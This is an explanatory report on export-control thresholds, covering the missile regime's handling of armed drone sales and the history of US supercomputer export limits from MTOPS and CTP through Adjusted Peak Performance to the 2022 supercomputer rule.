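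Sales have grown more slowly than the announcements might suggest. The September 2025 change was supposed to open the way for sales to Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* (2026), a company release from July, lists neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates among the customers for the MQ-9B, the newest version. Britain, Belgium and Japan's coast guard are flying it, and Canada, Denmark, Poland, Germany, India, Qatar and Taiwan have ordered it. Of these ten, only Qatar and Taiwan are outside the regime.

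The Qatari sale also came before the September decision. The State Department approved it in March 2025 at an estimated $1.96 billion, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Major Arms Sales*. Breaking Defense (2025) described it as the first sale of these drones to the Middle East. The United States had offered the United Arab Emirates up to 18 MQ-9Bs in November 2020, but that deal stalled along with talks over F-35 fighters, so the missile rules were evidently not the only obstacle to drone sales.

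### South Korea, where the numbers did change

By contrast, Washington and Seoul openly changed the figures in the guidelines that capped South Korea's missiles, which they could do because only two governments had to agree. By 2012 they had raised the range cap from 180 kilometres, set in 1979, to 800 kilometres, with heavier payloads allowed at shorter ranges. They removed the payload cap in 2017, allowed South Korea to build solid-fuel space rockets in 2020, and ended the guidelines in May 2021.

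North Korea's progress drove most of these changes. With a range of 800 kilometres, South Korea's missiles could reach all of North Korea, and the heavier warheads were meant to destroy bunkers deep underground. In 2024 the South Korean army paraded the Hyunmoo-5, which reportedly carries a warhead of about eight tonnes.

The advantage of raising the number was that everyone could see where the threshold stood at each date. But each increase made the next one easier to ask for, and after 42 years no threshold remained. The drone decisions kept the regime's figures the same, so anyone who looks only at the annex would think American policy had not changed since 1987.

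### Rival suppliers and a category that no longer fits

Supporters of reinterpretation argue that the category includes systems that are not equally dangerous. An F-16 carries several tonnes of weapons, flies much faster than a Reaper, and has been assigned by some NATO air forces to drop American nuclear bombs, yet its export faces no presumption of denial. Refusing to export the slower, less capable Reaper because it has no pilot is hard to justify on grounds of nuclear risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 also played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles, and adds that the effect of a speed threshold on proliferation is unclear.

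The speed threshold has its own weakness, because speed is a reasonable proxy for the risk of nuclear delivery but a poor one for military usefulness. Russia has done great damage in Ukraine with Iranian-designed Shahed drones, one-way weapons that fly at less than 200 kilometres per hour. They carry only about 50 kilograms, far too little for Category I.

The commercial argument is that refusing to sell drones only sends buyers to other suppliers. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank on Middle East policy, wrote that China, Turkey and others had filled the gap left by American restraint. Ford argued in 2020 that this also hurts non-proliferation, because the market goes to the sellers who ask the fewest questions.

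The record of sales supports the first half of this. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, but it has sold armed drones widely in the Middle East. Chinese makers advertise the Wing Loong II, one of the best known, with a weapons load of 480 kilograms. The drone appears designed to stay below the threshold, although the regime's definition of payload would add the weight of the sensors. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese drones before it asked for American ones.

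Turkey fits Ford's argument less well, because it has belonged to the regime since 1997. Its smaller export drone, the TB2, carries about 150 kilograms and falls in Category II. The larger Akinci carries about 1,500 kilograms, according to its maker Baykar, which puts it clearly in Category I. Baykar sold it to Saudi Arabia in 2023, with an agreement to make part of it there. So the competition came partly from a member that was already exporting drones it was supposed to refuse to export under the guidelines.

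### Will other members copy the method?

The main warning came from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, in February 2018, two years before the first decision. He argued that relaxing the controls on drones could legitimise relaxing them on ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies increasingly use those missiles in ordinary war. The argument that drones deserve lenient treatment because most owners use them for conventional missions would also apply to accurate missiles.

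The United States was the first government to take that step. Seven years after Van Diepen's speech, its January 2025 memorandum extended case-by-case review to certain Category I missiles, though only for selected partners. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the September 2025 change "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient" and recommends a more radical reform of the presumption of denial.

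There is less evidence that other members have followed. None appears to have published a rule like the American one. Turkey sold the Akinci to Saudi Arabia three years after the 2020 decision, but it had strong commercial reasons to do so. Britain and France had also shown in 1998 that a member could act independently without an American example. The regimes have also kept working to some extent. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that in 2025 states acted alone more often, while the regimes still made small updates to their lists.

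China has also revised its licensing of drones, autopilots and drone engines, with effect from 18 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The published criteria show what needs a licence but, like the American rules, give little indication of how often officials will grant one.

The greater harm from reinterpretation may be to American diplomacy. When Washington objected to the Black Shaheen, it could point to a published threshold and a strong presumption of denial, although its own supply of Trident to Britain already weakened its case. It has since relaxed that presumption three times unilaterally. If Russia or Turkey now decides to review some class of missile case by case, American officials will have to explain why it was legitimate for the United States to make such a decision but not for the other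 government. Changing review policy is also easy to repeat because it needs no agreement from other countries, and the United States did it again in 2026 for some AI chips.

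## How far and how fast did the supercomputer threshold rise?

In 1992 an American company needed a licence to export any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ten years later it could sell a machine of 190,000 MTOPS to most buyers in China without one. MTOPS is the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which is roughly the speed a computer would reach if all its processors were always busy. The US government raised its computer thresholds seven times between 1994 and 2002, while the members of the missile regime did not change their two thresholds.

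### The agreement with Japan, 1984 to 1994

Supercomputers were rare in the 1980s, and the United States and Japan were the main makers. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries, covering the buyers that CoCom's restrictions did not. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) calls the agreement the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers for non-proliferation.

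The Commerce Department set its threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992. A year later the United States decided to raise it to 2,000 under the agreement with Japan. Japan, which also had computers to sell, protested and would accept only 1,500. That figure became the American definition of a supercomputer on 24 February 1994, though the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) said in its announcement that the United States was still seeking 2,000.

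The same rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), required a licence to export computers of 6 MTOPS or more to Iran and Syria. Favoured countries could receive machines of up to 1,000 MTOPS under a general permission, or up to 500 MTOPS if they were on a list of nuclear concern. China qualified for neither, so the threshold for Chinese buyers was 260 MTOPS.

### Four tiers of countries

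President Clinton announced a much larger change in October 1995, and the bureau put it into force in January 1996. It deleted the word "supercomputer" from the regulations and sorted every country in the world into four tiers, according to how much risk officials saw in selling there:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence in 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | never |
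| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Poland, South Africa | above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | above 2,000 for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for all buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | exports essentially prohibited |

Officials expected machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on sale worldwide within two years, and had found a significant number of strategic uses for machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above. They wanted a policy that would stay effective for 18 to 24 months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996).

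Licensing fell immediately. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 financial year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms sold 77 such computers to China, all without an individual licence.

The two thresholds for Tier 3 meant that exporters of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS now had to work out whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian or military. Some officials and company staff told the GAO that the industry lacked the information to do this, particularly for customers in China.

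### Arzamas-16 and Changsha

The United States had refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear-related work. Russia then reportedly got 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. (The GAO counts 17 computers.) In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The US government first insisted that Russia send the computers back. After two years of talks it accepted their move to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov, which opened in October 1999.

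In the Chinese case, American officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre of the Chinese army. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun had allegedly sold it to the institute in 1997 without a licence. Hong Kong was in Tier 2 and China in Tier 3, so a computer that an American firm could ship to Hong Kong without a licence might need one to go on to an army laboratory on the mainland. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

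Both recipients were weapons laboratories, so the lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS applied to them, and neither case proves that 7,000 was too high for civilian buyers. But a single threshold of 2,000 for all of Tier 3 would have sent every sale above it to licensing officers, who could check the buyer against intelligence that computer dealers don't have.

### What Congress required

Congress reacted the same month the Sun computer was returned. Senator Thad Cochran, whose subcommittee oversaw the subject, later said Congress acted after learning that the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers. His statement appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a 1998 hearing.

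The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to verify every such computer on site after delivery.

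The Act also slowed future increases. The president could raise the notification threshold only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, the military uses of computers up to the new value, and what those uses would mean for national security. The new threshold could take effect 180 days after the report. Moving a country out of Tier 3 took 120 days.

An imaginary sale shows what this meant in practice. A computer of 5,000 MTOPS goes to a civilian university in China:

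- From January 1996 the exporter needs no licence and only has to keep records.
- From February 1998, when the Act's regulations came into force, the exporter must notify Commerce and wait ten days, and an official must inspect the computer after delivery.
- From January 2000 the notification threshold is 6,500, and both duties disappear.

The computer and the university stayed the same throughout. The exporter's duties grew because of a scandal, then fell away as the threshold rose.

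The inspections were the weakest part. The GAO noted that they could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating, and that China had allowed none until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. There were also too few staff. Embassy officials had inspected 20 computers in three years, and special teams from headquarters visited another 19 sites in 1997, but the Act required a visit for every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to some fifty countries. About 85 per cent of the high-performance computers that American firms exported in 1996 and most of 1997 were between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so most of the required visits were probably to the least powerful machines. In October 1999 Congress tied the inspections to the notification threshold, so that both would rise together. In January 2002 a Commerce official said there was still a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for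 computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

### The Cox Committee

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate whether two American satellite companies had passed technology to China. The committee also looked into computers, and it published its report on 25 May 1999. Congress had passed the 1998 Act eighteen months before the report came out, although McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the Act as partly a response to the committee.

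The committee found that exports of high-performance computers to China had increased, and that Chinese users were linking weaker machines together to get more computing power. It also found that private firms and state enterprises were so hard to tell apart that computers sold for civilian purposes had ended up in military use. China's resistance to inspections kept American officials from checking how the computers were used. The committee wanted Congress to require tests of how exported computers performed when linked together, and an annual intelligence assessment of computer sales to China. If China refused proper inspections, it wanted the United States to lower the thresholds for sales there.

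The Clinton administration agreed that computers sold to China should be for commercial use and that it needed to be able to visit them. But it thought that visiting every site would be wasteful and that no country would accept inspections without notice.

### The rises of 1999 to 2002

On 1 July 1999, five weeks after the Cox report, the administration promised to review the thresholds every six months. The first increase came that August, when the licence threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 12,300. The military threshold could in principle have risen at the same time, because the Act's waiting period applied only to the notification threshold. Instead, the administration chose to raise both the military and notification thresholds from 2,000 to 6,500 on 23 January 2000.

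It announced the next increase nine days after that. The military and notification thresholds would rise to 12,500, again after 180 days, on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days after that increase took effect, the administration announced another. By the time Congress's waiting period ended, the government itself considered each value nearly obsolete. The wait never stopped an increase, but it kept the notification threshold about one increase behind.

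Accounts of this period sometimes give the Tier 3 threshold as 12,300 and sometimes as 12,500, and both figures are correct. The licence threshold for civilian buyers was 12,300 from August 1999 to March 2000, and the threshold for military buyers and for notification was 12,500 from August 2000, according to the March rule in the Federal Register (2000).

The increase announced on 30 August 2000 ended the distinction between military and civilian buyers, which had lasted less than five years. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a single licence threshold of 28,000 MTOPS now applied to Tier 3, although the notification threshold did not rise until February 2001. In the months between, an exporter could send a 20,000 MTOPS machine to the Chinese army without a licence, provided it was not for weapons of mass destruction and no department objected to the notice.

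In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait for a new notification threshold to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson say this cut applied to the notice for moving countries between tiers, but the dates of later changes do not fit that account. According to the Commerce Department's page *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a rule of 19 January 2001 moved Lithuania to Tier 1 effective 19 May, 120 days later. The threshold that President Bush announced on 2 January 2002 took effect after 62 days.

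The January 2001 rule also merged Tiers 1 and 2 and raised the Tier 3 threshold from 28,000 to 85,000. Clinton announced these changes ten days before he left office. He said he favoured ending the controls on these computers because no meaningful standard for them existed, but was keeping the controls because the 1998 Act required it. He advised the next administration to ask Congress for a repeal. The House rejected one in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

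### The thresholds in order

| In force from | MTOPS | What an export above it triggered | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | licence, as a supercomputer | almost all |
| Feb 1994 | 1,500 | licence, as a supercomputer | all but Japan |
| Feb 1994 | 260 | licence, as a digital computer | China and others without wider permissions |
| Jan 1996 | 10,000 | licence | Tier 2 |
| Jan 1996 | 7,000 | licence, any buyer | Tier 3 |
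| Jan 1996 | 2,000 | licence, military and weapons-related buyers | Tier 3 |
| Feb 1998 | 2,000 | notice before export, inspection afterwards | Tier 3 |
| Aug 1999 | 20,000 | licence | Tier 2 |
| Aug 1999 | 12,300 | licence, civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| Jan 2000 | 6,500 | licence for military buyers; notice for all | Tier 3 |
| Mar 2000 | 33,000 | licence | Tier 2 |
| Mar 2000 | 20,000 | licence, civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
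| Aug 2000 | 12,500 | licence for military buyers; notice for all | Tier 3 |
| Oct 2000 | 45,000 | licence | Tier 2 |
| Oct 2000 | 28,000 | licence, any buyer | Tier 3 |
| Jan 2001 | 85,000 | licence, any buyer | Tier 3 |
| Feb 2001 | 28,000 | notice | Tier 3 |
| Mar 2002 | 190,000 | licence, any buyer | Tier 3 |
| Dec 2003 | 190,000 | control in general; below it, no licence or exception needed | all but embargoed countries |

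The last two rows give the same number for two different thresholds. From March 2002 an exporter could send a computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 under a licence exception, which came with conditions. In December 2003 the government raised the control threshold itself from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) explains. Exporters then no longer needed the exception for computers below that threshold, apart from exports to a few sanctioned countries.

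### How fast is that?

From 195 to 190,000 is a factor of 974. Ten doublings make 1,024, so over ten years the threshold doubled about once a year.

The thresholds of 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 are not directly comparable, because the first applied to almost every destination and the second only to Tier 3. A buyer in France faced no threshold at all after 1996. It is fairer to follow one kind of buyer, such as a civilian company in China. Its threshold rose from 260 MTOPS in February 1994 to 190,000 in March 2002, a factor of 731 in eight years, or a doubling every ten months. That is still close to the rough figure of one doubling a year.

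The threshold rose at a very uneven pace. For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the January 1996 threshold of 7,000 MTOPS lasted 42 months, nearly twice as long as its designers had planned. The next two values lasted seven months each, and 28,000 lasted only three. Between August 1999 and March 2002 the threshold doubled about every six and a half months. Some of this was catching up after the long gap. But the threshold tripled between October 2000 and January 2001, and computers did not become three times faster in those months, so a good part of the rise must have come from officials giving up on controlling these machines.

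Officials also chose thresholds by looking at what was about to go on sale, whereas the missile negotiators of 1987 had started from the weight of a crude bomb. Harold Johnson of the GAO testified in *Export Controls* (2000) that the administration based the thresholds it announced in July 1999 for military buyers on the expected speed of machines with four and eight Intel Pentium processors, which it thought would reach the market a year later. The 2002 threshold of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly had a similar origin. Intel had introduced its Itanium chip, and a popular type of server with 32 of them ran at about that speed. The new threshold let American firms sell that server to Tier 3 countries without a licence.

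Ordinary computers had meanwhile overtaken the older thresholds. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The weakest of them was about thirty times as powerful as the machines that needed a licence in 1992, and four times as powerful as the minimum for a supercomputer under the American definition of 1994. In 1998, the law would have required ten days' notice before an exporter could send one to a school in Russia, and a visit from an American official to check that it was still there.

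## What did the computer threshold measure, and why was the measure replaced?

Exporters calculated a computer's CTP rating without running the machine, by putting the processor's technical data into a formula in the regulations. The result was a single theoretical maximum in MTOPS. The formula applied from August 1991 to April 2006.

### Three steps to a CTP rating

The first step was to find the rate of each computing element, meaning each circuit that does arithmetic. If a chip could add and multiply at the same time, the adder and the multiplier counted as two elements.

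The second step adjusted the rate for word length, the number of bits the computer uses to hold a number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits and a 32-bit number about seven, so an operation on the longer number does more work. The exporter multiplied the rate by 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96), which is 1 for 64 bits and 2/3 for 32 bits.

The third step combined the performance of the elements. If they shared one memory, the fastest element counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent, presumably because doubling the number of processors does not quite double the speed. If they had separate memories, the percentage counted for each additional element fell from 75 to 30 as more were added, and fell further if the links between elements were very slow.

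Take Intel's Pentium III Xeon of 1999, which ran at 550 million cycles per second. Its fastest unit worked on 32-bit numbers and could finish two additions and two multiplications per cycle. That makes two elements, each with a rate of 1,100 million operations per second. The word-length adjustment reduces each to 733. Combining them gives 733 + (0.75 × 733), or 1,283 MTOPS. A server with several of these chips goes through the same sum with more elements:

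| Processors | Elements | Sum | MTOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 733.3 × 1.75 | 1,283 |
| 2 | 4 | 733.3 × 3.25 | 2,383 |
| 4 | 8 | 733.3 × 6.25 | 4,583 |
| 8 | 16 | 733.3 × 12.25 | 8,983 |

These figures are within one MTOPS of the manufacturer's estimates that GAO published in November 1999. In the same list, the estimates for the four- and eight-processor versions of the next Xeon are 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS, just under the July thresholds of 6,500 and 12,300.

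The table also shows a problem with rating whole machines. At the time, an American firm could export single processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China or Russia without a licence, and GAO noted that most of the other parts for four- and eight-processor computers were uncontrolled too. A firm could therefore ship these buyers eight 1,283-MTOPS chips without a licence, although a server built from them rated 8,983 MTOPS.

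### What the rating left out

Two computers that can each perform a billion 64-bit additions per second and nothing else both rate 1,000 MTOPS, even if one has much slower memory. To add a long list of pairs of numbers, the processor must fetch two numbers from memory and store one for each addition. That is 24 bytes per addition, or 24 billion bytes per second at full speed. If the first computer's memory can transfer data at that rate, the computer runs at full speed. If the second computer's memory can transfer only 1.2 billion bytes per second, its processor is idle 95 per cent of the time, and a job that takes the first computer a day takes the second almost three weeks.

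Weapons calculations are often of this kind. A simulation of an explosion divides the device into many small cells and repeatedly calculates the pressure, temperature and movement in each one. The data for all the cells doesn't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor chip, so the simulation's speed depends heavily on the speed of the main memory.

The links between processors matter for a similar reason. If each processor handles one region of the device, it has to send its results at the edges to neighbouring processors before they can start the next step. CTP partly accounted for link speed in machines with separate memories, but only up to a modest 20 million bytes per second, and it left out the delay before a message arrives. It also left out software, and careful tuning can double the speed of some programs.

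GAO made most of these points in December 2000 when it called for an end to MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, two other reviews reached the same conclusion within months. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought existing controls on software were a more reliable way to restrict technology. The think tank CSIS argued that neither MTOPS "nor any other parameter" could adequately measure a system's performance, because buyers now got their computing power by linking many machines. Defenders of MTOPS argued that it gave officials and exporters one scale for every type of computer, and that an imperfect scale was better than none.

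### When raising the threshold does not help

Part of the problem with the computer threshold was that ordinary machines had come to exceed it. That is easy to fix, at least technically, because raising the threshold frees ordinary machines from control and still covers the powerful ones.

A threshold works only if the measure ranks computers in the right order. Suppose an office server rates 9,000 MTOPS and a specialised supercomputer rates 5,000, but the supercomputer is much better at weapons calculations. A threshold of 4,000 controls both, and a threshold of 10,000 releases both. A threshold of 7,000 controls the server and releases the supercomputer, the opposite of what officials want. No threshold controls only the supercomputer, and officials who gradually raise the threshold will release the supercomputer first.

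This had happened to CTP by the early 2000s. The specialised machines were vector supercomputers from firms such as Cray and NEC. They apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and have memory fast enough to keep the processor supplied. Most other computers had scalar processors, which handle numbers one or a few at a time and cost far less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says experts agreed that the formula no longer ranked computers by their real value, and that it "significantly overstated" systems built from mass-market scalar processors relative to true vector machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, which is lower than the rating of a single Pentium III Xeon.

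The formula had also become hard to apply. Exporters sometimes needed a chip maker's confidential design details to use it, and even then experts disagreed about the result. Firms could therefore no longer be sure of classifying their own machines correctly.

The first serious criticism of MTOPS came in 1995, when a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that it was a poor basis for control. The government kept the measure for another ten years and went on raising the threshold, which it could do alone. Replacing MTOPS required every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree, and it also raised a legal question in the United States, because Congress had written the measure into the 1998 Act.

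### Adjusted Peak Performance

An advisory committee of American industry and government experts developed the formula for a new measure. The United States and Japan proposed the measure in 2005, and the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law on 24 April 2006.

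Adjusted Peak Performance counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. (Floating point is the computer's version of scientific notation.) For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of such operations per cycle by the number of cycles per second, which gives its rate R. Each rate then gets a weight W, and the rating is the sum:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

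W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. A vector processor must have instructions for whole rows of numbers, at least two vector units, and at least eight registers holding at least 64 numbers each. This definition excludes the small vector-like units that makers had added to ordinary chips for video and sound.

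The weights are a rough correction for the waiting described above. The bureau based the 0.9 on the share of peak speed that vector machines reached in practice on "applications of interest". APP still doesn't measure the memory itself, and the guide describes the rating as independent of it, so every scalar machine gets a weight of 0.3 however good its memory is.

The 32-bit unit that produced the eight-processor Xeon server's entire CTP rating does not count under the new measure. Each chip could finish one 64-bit operation per cycle, so R is 0.00055 teraflops and the weighted figure is 0.000165. The eight chips together rate 0.0013 WT. The first APP threshold was 0.75 WT, more than five hundred times as high.

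The gap is partly due to the server's age, but the change of measure also greatly relaxed controls on newer scalar machines. The threshold of 190,000 MTOPS was reportedly based on a server with 32 Itanium chips. The bureau's guide rates 32 chips of a later, faster Itanium model at about 0.061 WT, a twelfth of the new threshold. A firm could therefore export a scalar machine many times more powerful than the original server without a licence. Congress could not easily see this, because no fixed rate converts MTOPS into WT. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the change did not fully address the foreign availability, military uses and security effects of the newly decontrolled computers, although the 1998 Act required it to.

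### How APP treats linked machines

Under APP the rating of a large machine depends heavily on what connects its parts. The guide tells exporters to add up all the processors if the maker designed special hardware to join them. If the links are standard products such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, only the fastest single unit, or node, counts. The old rules had followed the same practice. The figures below come from the guide's examples, rounded:

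| Machine | Processors | Connection | APP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster of AMD servers | 4,096 | Ethernet | 0.006 WT |
| Cray XT3, with AMD processors of the same speed | 4,096 | Cray's own network | 6.4 WT |
| SGI Altix 4700, with Itanium processors | 10,240 | SGI's own links within each 512-processor node, InfiniBand between nodes | 0.98 WT |
| NEC SX-8, with vector processors | 512 | NEC's own switch | 7.4 WT |

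The NEC has a higher APP than the Cray although its unweighted peak speed is less than half as high, so APP did what its designers wanted for vector machines. The ratings in the first two rows are harder to defend. The Cray is better at problems that require processors to keep exchanging results, but far less than a thousand times better, and the two would perform about the same on work that divides into independent pieces. The exemption has a practical basis, because a government can't license a cluster that the buyer assembles later from ordinary servers and cables. But it means that APP never measured the total power of clusters, which was the main complaint of CSIS and the Cox Committee.

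### The APP threshold since 2006

Later increases followed decisions by the Wassenaar members. The American threshold rose to 8 WT in 2013, 16 in 2016, 29 in 2018 and 70 in 2021, where it appears to have stayed. The rise from 0.75 to 70 WT, a factor of 93, took fifteen years, so the threshold doubled about every two and a quarter years. The MTOPS threshold had doubled roughly once a year. The slower pace is probably due in part to the cluster exemption, because server makers have no reason to complain until a single ordinary server comes close to the threshold.

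According to Intel, American rules of November 2007 introduced gigaflops, or billions of floating-point operations per second, as a measure for processors sold separately. Chip makers still calculate APP as well, and AMD (2026) lists the values for its server chips in a document from April.

### The supercomputer rule of October 2022

The government deleted the word "supercomputer" from its regulations in 1996 and brought it back in October 2022. The 1994 definition was a single CTP value. The new one, reproduced in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), covers a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, the volume of a room slightly larger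 than a tennis court with a four-metre ceiling.

Unusually, the rule applies this threshold to the supercomputer that the exported goods will go into or support, not to the goods themselves. An exporter needs a licence to send certain chips, computers and components to China if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer there or help to build, run or repair one. Officials presume denial, but they judge applications individually when the buyer in China has its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. The rule also covers some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Under the rule, a chip far too weak to cross any threshold of its own can need a licence because of the machine it is going into, so the rule deals with the box of eight Xeons and the Ethernet cluster, which CTP and APP could not.

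It also brings back the problem of knowing what a buyer intends. The bureau partly addressed this problem by naming 28 Chinese organisations that it believed were involved in supercomputing for military or nuclear purposes, and applying stricter rules to sales involving them.

The most likely reason for adding volume is that a limit on total speed alone would cover too many computers. Every large internet company has 100 petaflops spread over thousands of servers that work on separate tasks. A machine that works on one problem needs fast links, and its cabinets stand close together because fast links are easier to build over short cables. A government can estimate volume from a floor plan, whereas judging the links would require defining each type of network, and the Ethernet and InfiniBand exemption had shown how badly such definitions can fit. Like repeatability in lathes, though, volume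 is only a proxy for the property that matters. A crowded hall of unconnected servers could meet the threshold, and a builder could avoid it by spreading a real supercomputer over a bigger hall with somewhat longer cables.

Dividing 100 petaflops by the volume gives about 2.4 teraflops per cubic foot, so the threshold works much like a density. Progress in chips makes it easier to reach every year. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, has a peak of about 67 teraflops on 32-bit numbers. About 3,000 of them reach 200 petaflops and fit comfortably in the space. Within a year or two, commercial AI companies were buying H100s in larger numbers than that.

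The 2022 definition also counts 32-bit speed at half the value of 64-bit speed. CTP had counted it at two-thirds, and APP at zero. The drafters of APP had in mind simulations of nuclear weapons and aircraft, which need 64-bit numbers. AI models can be trained with numbers of 32 bits or fewer, so a measure that ignored them would have missed much of the computing that concerned the US government in 2022. The chip rules issued the same day used a different set of parameters.

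## How can a threshold be justified, and were the computer thresholds?

Even if a measure ranks computers well, officials still have to decide where to put the threshold. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Stanford study that criticised MTOPS, also proposed a way to decide. It identified the conditions that must hold before any threshold makes sense and used them to work out a range of acceptable values. The administration relied on the study when it set the thresholds of January 1996.

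### Need, ability and control

Goodman and colleagues found three premises behind the computer controls:

1. Need. Some problems "of great national security importance" require high-performance computers. Without them a country cannot solve these problems, or can solve them only "in severely degraded forms".
2. Ability. Some countries of concern have the "scientific and military wherewithal" to pursue such uses.
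3. Control. The computers have features "that permit effective forms of control".

If the premise of need or of ability fails, a government has no reason to restrict the machines. A computer that can design an advanced fighter does little for a country whose factories cannot build one. If only the premise of control fails, the government has a reason to restrict the machines but cannot do so effectively.

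Goodman and colleagues thought that all three premises held during the Cold War, when a supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars and came with the maker's engineers. By 1995 the two traditional arguments for need, codebreaking and nuclear weapons, had weakened. Codebreakers who try every possible key can divide the keys among many ordinary computers, so Goodman and colleagues dropped codebreaking as a basis for any threshold. A personal computer was enough to design a first nuclear weapon. More advanced designs required both at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from nuclear tests, and without the data probably no computer then on sale would have been enough. The case for need therefore rested mostly on conventional weapons, such as quieter submarines, better sensors and stealth aircraft.

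Need is hard to measure because engineers know which computer they use but seldom know the weakest one that would do the job. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189 MTOPS IBM mainframe. Its senior computing staff later estimated that a 0.8 MTOPS minicomputer would just have met their requirements. The study covered about 700 uses in the US Defense Department, but its researchers had about three months and could interview the people behind only a small fraction of them. Their figures for need are informed estimates, and some may be far too high.

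### The two bounds

The premise of control gives a lower bound for the threshold, because below some speed computers are too common for any licensing office to track. Goodman and colleagues listed what makes a machine hard to control: small size, age, a low entry price, large numbers in use, sale through dealers, and ease of upgrading. Companies told them that tracking became difficult at between about 200 and several thousand machines. Goodman and colleagues also assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when owners start to sell it second-hand.

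A buyer can upgrade a computer from below the threshold to above it. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a server with two processors for $128,000 and the same model with eighteen for $1.2 million. An owner could add processors without the maker's help, so the maker might not know that the machine had become more powerful.

The premise of need gives an upper bound on the threshold. No licence requirement can prevent a military use that a machine below the lower bound can handle, so such uses are excluded. Of the remaining uses, the one that needs the least computing power sets the upper bound, because a higher threshold would release the machines it requires.

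The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. More than two-thirds of the military uses for which there was adequate data could run on machines below it. Of the rest, one group needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS and a second at least about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have satisfied all three premises. A threshold of 3,000 would have required licences for machines that anyone could get, and one of 9,000 would have left machines capable of the first group's uses uncontrolled.

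The authors also forecast the lower bound, and their figures show how quickly the room for a threshold shrinks:

| Date | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Uses from 7,000 | Uses from 10,000 | Room for a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | a licence can restrict them | a licence can restrict them | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 | lost | a licence can restrict them | 7,500 to 10,000 |
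| Before 2000 | above 16,000 | lost | lost | only for uses that need more than 16,000 |

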